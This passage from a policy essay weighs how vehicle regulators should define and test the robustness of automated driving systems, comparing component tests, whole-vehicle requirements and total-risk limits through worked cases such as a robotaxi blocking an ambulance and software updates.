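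If approval is partly an experiment, the authority can at least run it as one by starting with few cars, stating in advance which results would stop it, and publishing what it finds. RDW has done a small part of this with Tesla's assistance system. It changed the reporting from yearly to monthly and says it may investigate or impose measures based on what it learns, but its explanation doesn't include a figure that would trigger either.

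## Which meaning of robustness a regulator should adopt

The best definition of robustness for a regulator is that the whole vehicle keeps meeting its safety requirements wherever its maker intends it to drive. A regulator could instead call a car robust if its components keep working under listed perturbations, or do without a robustness test and ask only whether the car poses an unreasonable risk. A regulator that adopts the whole-vehicle definition still needs component tests as evidence and a limit on total risk as a backstop, but neither can replace that definition.

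### A minimum for each component

Under the component meaning, the authority lists the components that matter for safety, the perturbations each must withstand, and the minimum performance each must keep. For example, a pedestrian detector might have to find 95% of pedestrians at every rainfall rate up to 20 millimetres an hour. The car is robust if every component stays above its minimum under every listed perturbation.

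ISO/IEC's draft on neural networks comes closest to this because it has developers name the perturbations and set a pass mark in advance, though it covers only the networks, not the cars. The idea also has public support. Consumer Reports (2026), an American product-testing organisation, told NHTSA that in its survey of 2,130 adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it. That test would cover responding to people and objects as well as detecting them, so a detector alone couldn't pass it.

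The argument for the component meaning has three premises:

1. An authority can enforce only what it can measure in the same way for every maker.
2. It can measure components in this way, since two laboratories that run the same detector on the same images should get nearly the same score.
3. Whether a car is safe in some condition depends on whether its components stay above their minimums there.

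The premise about measurement is mostly right for modular systems, but an end-to-end system may have no components to measure. The premise about safety is wrong because lidar can make up for a weak camera, and a car can still hit an object it has detected. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, concludes that an AI driving system cannot be certified by testing each element and adding up the results.

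Component tests are useful for rejecting bad systems early and for comparing software versions, but they are a poor definition of what the authority wants. A defender could compare them to the eyesight test people take before they drive, and the Forum itself compares checks on a car's sensors to the physical examination for a driving licence. But nobody gets a licence for good eyesight alone, and many countries let people with one good eye drive.

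### The whole vehicle, throughout its domain

Under the whole-vehicle meaning, a car is robust if it meets each of its safety requirements at least as often as the authority demands, in every condition in its operational design domain (ODD). For example, one requirement might be to pass parked vans slowly enough to stop for someone who steps out 20 metres ahead. The car must also reach a safe state when it leaves that domain or when a part fails.

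The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles and the UN rules are close to this, since both cover ordinary traffic, emergencies and breakdowns. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have makers describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using backups or switching off some driving functions.

The argument again has three premises:

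1. People get hurt because of what the vehicle does, whichever component caused it.
2. The ODD is the maker's own statement of where the car can drive, so it is fair to hold the maker to it.
3. Every domain has an edge and every part can fail, so the car also needs a safe way to give up.

However, a maker can shrink the ODD until its car passes. Commercial pressure won't prevent this, because excluding one rare condition loses few fares. To counter this, the International Transport Forum suggests that authorities help define minimum ODDs. For instance, a city could require every robotaxi to handle a cloudburst, because one can start during a trip.

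An authority can test "every condition" by dividing the ODD into conditions and drawing random scenarios from each, which answers the objection that such testing is impossible. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure in one condition show with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most 0.1% of that condition's scenarios. Testing 20 conditions this way takes 60,000 simulated runs, or about two weeks on one computer at 20 seconds per run. The results support a limit on the failure rate only as far as the simulator is realistic, and they cannot show that the car never fails.

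The main cost is that someone has to write the requirements and limits. The UN rules leave most of that work to makers.

### No separate test

On the third view, the authority judges whether the car's overall risk is unreasonable, and robustness needs no separate test. No regulator holds this view fully, but the UN rules lean towards it in how authorities assess a car. Authorities rely less on tests with pass marks than on what Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) describes as structured evidence of no unreasonable risk.

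1. An authority already has to refuse a car that poses an unreasonable risk.
2. A lack of robustness matters only if it adds to that risk.
3. An assessment of risk therefore already includes every lack of robustness that matters.

This view applies equally to modular and end-to-end systems, gives makers no list of tests to tune for, and covers hazards nobody has thought of. It also keeps a regulator from refusing a car that would save many lives just because the car does badly in some rare condition.

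The weak point is the step from risk to the assessment of risk. Let *q* be the share of driving time in a given condition and *h* the expected deaths per hour in that condition. A limit *H* on total risk requires

Σ *qh* ≤ *H*,

summed over all conditions. A whole-vehicle requirement, put in the same terms, sets a limit on *h* in each condition separately. If none of those limits is higher than *H*, a car that meets them all also meets the limit on the total, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value. The reverse isn't true. Suppose *H* is the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and a car causes half that in ordinary driving but ten times that in heavy rain, which makes up 0.5% of its hours. Its total is about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, so it passes easily.

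A defender could fairly answer that "unreasonable" in the law can describe a risk confined to heavy rain as well as the total risk. On that reading, the authority needs a list of conditions, with a limit and evidence for each, which amounts to the whole-vehicle meaning.

The authority can approve a life-saving car but keep it off the road in the condition it handles badly. The authority has to weigh the lives the car saves against the danger in that condition only when the condition arrives without warning.

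A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. The International Transport Forum describes a case in which automated cars reduce deaths overall, but most of the people they still kill are children or emergency workers. It cites a study of eight pedestrian detectors in which the share of children missed was 20% higher than the share of adults. The Forum's other argument against comparing totals was that each robotaxi company had driven only one to three million miles. That argument is much weaker now that Waymo has passed 300 million.

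Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", and that comparing a car with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. According to the proposal that led to the UN's working group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI. Fixed limits are most useful to an authority that can't judge a safety case itself.

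### Four hard cases

The table shows what an authority would probably do under each meaning.

| The car | Component minimums | Whole vehicle | Total risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives steadily but badly | Refuses it if a listed component is at fault | Refuses it | Refuses it if the harm is large enough |
| Stops when unsure and blocks an ambulance | Approves it | Refuses it, if giving way is a requirement | Probably approves it |
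| Behaves differently after an update | Retests the components | Retests the driving | Reviews the safety case |
| Meets a hazard nobody had listed | Has no rule for it | Can hold the maker to its claim | Can act if the risk proves unreasonable |

#### Steady but bad

The research agent LBC drove far worse than InterFuser but kept as large a share of its driving score under disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a system has established performance under standard conditions before its robustness is tested. Some people would call LBC "robust but bad" and others "not robust", but the regulator doesn't need to settle which is right because it should refuse to approve LBC either way.

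A car with perfect perception but a consistently reckless planner is harder to catch, because it would pass every component test unless the tests also covered planning.

#### The blocked ambulance

A robotaxi that stops in its lane whenever it can't interpret a scene can block an ambulance behind it, even when its detectors are working perfectly and it has reached what its maker calls a safe state.

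A limit on total risk probably wouldn't stop the maker from selling a car that sometimes blocks ambulances. If a fleet of 3,000 cars blocks 20 ambulances a year and one delay in 100 causes a death, that is 0.2 deaths in about 11 million hours, or roughly a fifth of the EU's indicative figure. The authority might not count these deaths, because the EU's definition covers risk to occupants and other road users, not to a patient waiting at home.

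The whole-vehicle meaning gives the right answer only if the safety requirements include letting emergency vehicles through. According to Consumer Reports, the draft UN rules cover appropriate reactions to priority vehicles and unreasonable disruption to traffic. The reporting rules are weaker. According to SAE's comment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, makers don't have to report a car that stops in an unsafe place or gets into conflicts on its way to a stop. An authority might therefore approve a car under a good requirement and never learn that the car violates it.

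The International Transport Forum distinguishes "fail-safe" systems, which stop performing their function and move to a safe condition, from "fail-degraded" systems, which continue safely at reduced performance. For this case, a regulator could require fail-degraded behaviour, so that a car that cannot interpret the situation pulls over to the kerb at walking pace. The Forum also suggests that fire engines broadcast their status by radio. This would replace a difficult judgement with a simple rule, but the car would still have to handle an ambulance whose transmitter is broken.

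#### The update

Component tests are most useful here because they are quick to repeat and isolate what changed. But they would probably have missed Waymo's school bus fault, which arose in a feature the update hadn't changed.

The International Transport Forum suggests recertifying a car when its hardware or software changes beyond a certain threshold. It would be better to base that threshold on how much the driving changes than on how much the code changes, because a small change to the code can have large effects. Suppose the old and new versions are tested on the same 10,000 scenarios and each fails 10, but the old version passed 8 of the scenarios that the new one fails. Because the totals are identical, only a scenario-by-scenario comparison reveals those 8 new failures. The maker should have to explain each of them before release.

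The Forum also worries that driving software may change itself in use and so invalidate its certificate. The UN rules assume that the software doesn't learn in the vehicle, so for now authorities mainly have to deal with updates the maker chooses to send.

#### The unlisted hazard

Under the whole-vehicle meaning, the authority can act after a crash even if the hazard was not on any test list. If the car hits a truck lying on its side on a road within its operational design domain, the maker's claim was false, and the authority can act without first showing that such crashes are common. If the rule instead limited total risk, the maker could reply that one crash hardly changes the average.

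Before approval, the authority can only search widely and estimate how incomplete its list is. The International Transport Forum wants authorities to collect crashes and near misses and turn them into test scenarios, as aviation does with its accidents. Authorities can also use this collection to estimate what is missing. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If 30 types appear only once in 200 reports, the chance is about 15%, and the list is far from complete. The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so it is less reliable after a fleet moves to a new city.

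The Forum also suggests a kind of learner's permit, under which the car would drive in a given operational design domain (ODD) with a human supervisor on board until the authority has enough confidence in the car. This would reveal some hazards that nobody had listed, while the supervisor can still take over.

### General standards or standards for cars

If the authority adopts the whole-vehicle meaning, someone has to decide which conditions count and what the limits are. European institutions disagree about how much of this a standard for all AI can specify.

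According to Tamponi and colleagues, the EU's Joint Research Centre, in a 2024 report on standards for the AI Act, prefers a small number of requirements that apply to AI in every sector, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. They say the Centre also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, a combination they consider hardly feasible. They think the Commission's request to the standards bodies is easier to meet because it asks for at least a range of technical options that a provider can choose from.

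They themselves propose a common core of general standards, with separate standards for each field beneath it. The field standards would identify what causes perturbations and suggest ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also maintain a shared repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, where companies could add new methods and report how well they worked. The repository would also direct companies to regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials of AI under realistic conditions.

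To show that context matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The kidney cancer detector's training and test images also came from different sources, which weakens the example. The studies differ partly in what the researchers chose to examine, and a hospital might reasonably want both tests for both systems.

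A standard written for both cars and software that ranks job applicants can't specify how much rain a car must withstand, because rain on a lens is irrelevant to the software.

#### Comparability and legal certainty

A vehicle authority needs to compare robotaxis with each other, which requires the same road conditions and the same limits. It doesn't need a general standard that makes results comparable across sectors, such as between a robotaxi and a hiring tool. Comparability is therefore an argument for a standard for cars, as long as countries share it. The UN working party's secretary told Xinhua that the new rules matter mainly because they replace fragmented national approaches. Yet China is adding more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). If every country sets its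 own thresholds, the detailed requirements will again differ from country to country.

General standards offer more legal certainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal will have an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act's requirements. A company can then see which clause satisfies which duty. The repository would have no such status, since Tamponi and colleagues describe companies' contributions as only informative. A cautious company might therefore use an outdated test from the official standard instead of a better one in the repository. This matters less for cars, because Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly, but vehicle rules could create the same incentive.

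#### Cost and obsolescence

More standards take more work to write, and the European bodies are already late with the general ones. The Joint Research Centre's caution makes sense for a field with no experts of its own, but cars already have a UN working group on AI. In January 2026 the group was building a repository of use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Its draft reference document sorts risks into six categories, such as an improper definition of the system's intended use, according to UNECE's summary. UNECE also reports that in July the group discussed separating core concepts from implementations, much like the layers Tamponi and colleagues propose. The extra work for cars should therefore be modest.

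Detailed standards also go out of date faster. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework. The best protection is to put requirements and test methods in separate documents. A requirement such as "Stop for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead on a wet road" will still make sense in 2040, when today's simulators and image corruptions will be obsolete.

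#### Designing to the test

A public repository helps honest makers, but it also lets every maker see what to tune for. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* acknowledges this problem in Europe's consumer crash-test programme. Systems tuned to narrow tests may score well but do worse under small, realistic variations, so the programme has built robustness into its crash avoidance tests for the first time. These tests are the closest thing to a working model of vehicle-level robustness testing, although a crash avoidance rating covers far less than approval of an automated driving system (ADS).

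The International Transport Forum recommends that authorities keep updating test scenarios and randomise them, but random tests make comparisons between cars noisier. Suppose two cars would each pass 98% of all possible scenarios, and the authority tests each on a different set of 500. Their scores could differ by 1.7 percentage points by chance. With 50,000 simulated scenarios each, the difference would rarely exceed 0.2 points. On a test track, where 50,000 runs are impossible, the authority could give both cars the same secret scenarios and replace them afterwards.

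A good compromise would be to publish the scenario types, ranges and pass marks, but keep the specific scenarios chosen for testing secret. The Forum mentions a British pool of 250,000 scenarios that could help supply them. Participants earn access by contributing valid new scenarios.

### Grades of robustness

A regulator could grade robustness instead of setting a single pass mark. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) proposes six levels for AI models, inspired by SAE's levels of driving automation. The last column applies the six levels to a traffic-sign detector.

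| Level | What the model withstands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what ordinary training provides | Signs like those in its training data |
| 1 | Natural changes in the data | Signs against an unfamiliar sky |
| 2 | The worst case of one risk | The most harmful small change to an image |
| 3 | Several chosen risks | Such changes, and also blur and misleading backgrounds |
| 4 | All known risks | Everything on the current list |
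| 5 | Known risks and new ones it adds itself, in line with human values | No existing detector |

Chen and Das suggest that the law could require higher levels for high-risk uses. They add that a fixed set of test data may be enough for Level 1, but from Level 2 upwards an examiner has to actively search for failures.

The order of the levels suits computer security better than road safety. A detector that resists tiny changes to pixels ranks above one that copes with natural changes such as bad weather, though a road authority should usually care more about the weather. The levels count kinds of risk but set no minimum performance, so a model that performs equally badly under every known risk might qualify for Level 4. They also apply to models, so they have all the limits of component tests, and even Level 4 gives no assurance about an unlisted hazard.

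A single robustness score can't show which conditions a vehicle can handle. Electrical equipment carries a code with one digit for protection against dust and another for water, because an average of the two would be useless. A robotaxi's certificate could likewise give separate limits, such as rain up to 20 millimetres an hour, fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, and no snow. These limits would help the regulator and also help a city decide when to keep the cars off its streets.

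### Which disagreements matter for approval

Some of the dispute is only about words. The International Transport Forum uses "robustness" for how well a car handles situations it wasn't trained for, and "resilience" for its ability to perform fallback manoeuvres. The whole-vehicle meaning of robustness covers both. In another chapter, the Forum calls a system robust if it strongly resists failure but can break down suddenly once its tolerances are exceeded, and its glossary gives the ISO/IEC definition instead. Approval doesn't depend on whether the fallback is called robustness or resilience, as long as someone tests it. Nor does it depend on whether resistance to stickers counts as robustness or cybersecurity, as long as one of the two teams checks it.

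Other disagreements about what robustness means would change the regulator's decision. Suppose a robotaxi's camera software finds 93% of pedestrians in heavy rain, below a component minimum of 95%. Its lidar finds the rest, and the car stops for every pedestrian. It also drives past 2% of stopped school buses, above the whole-vehicle limit of 0.1%. Yet its estimated total risk is half the EU's indicative figure.

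An authority that uses component minimums refuses the car for the wrong reason, its camera. An authority that looks only at total risk approves it. An authority that uses the whole-vehicle meaning tells the maker to fix the school bus problem, or approves the car only for times and streets without school buses. Under mutual recognition, the maker could apply to the most lenient of the three authorities. Countries that accept one another's approvals therefore need to agree on limits for particular conditions as well as on the words "unreasonable risk".
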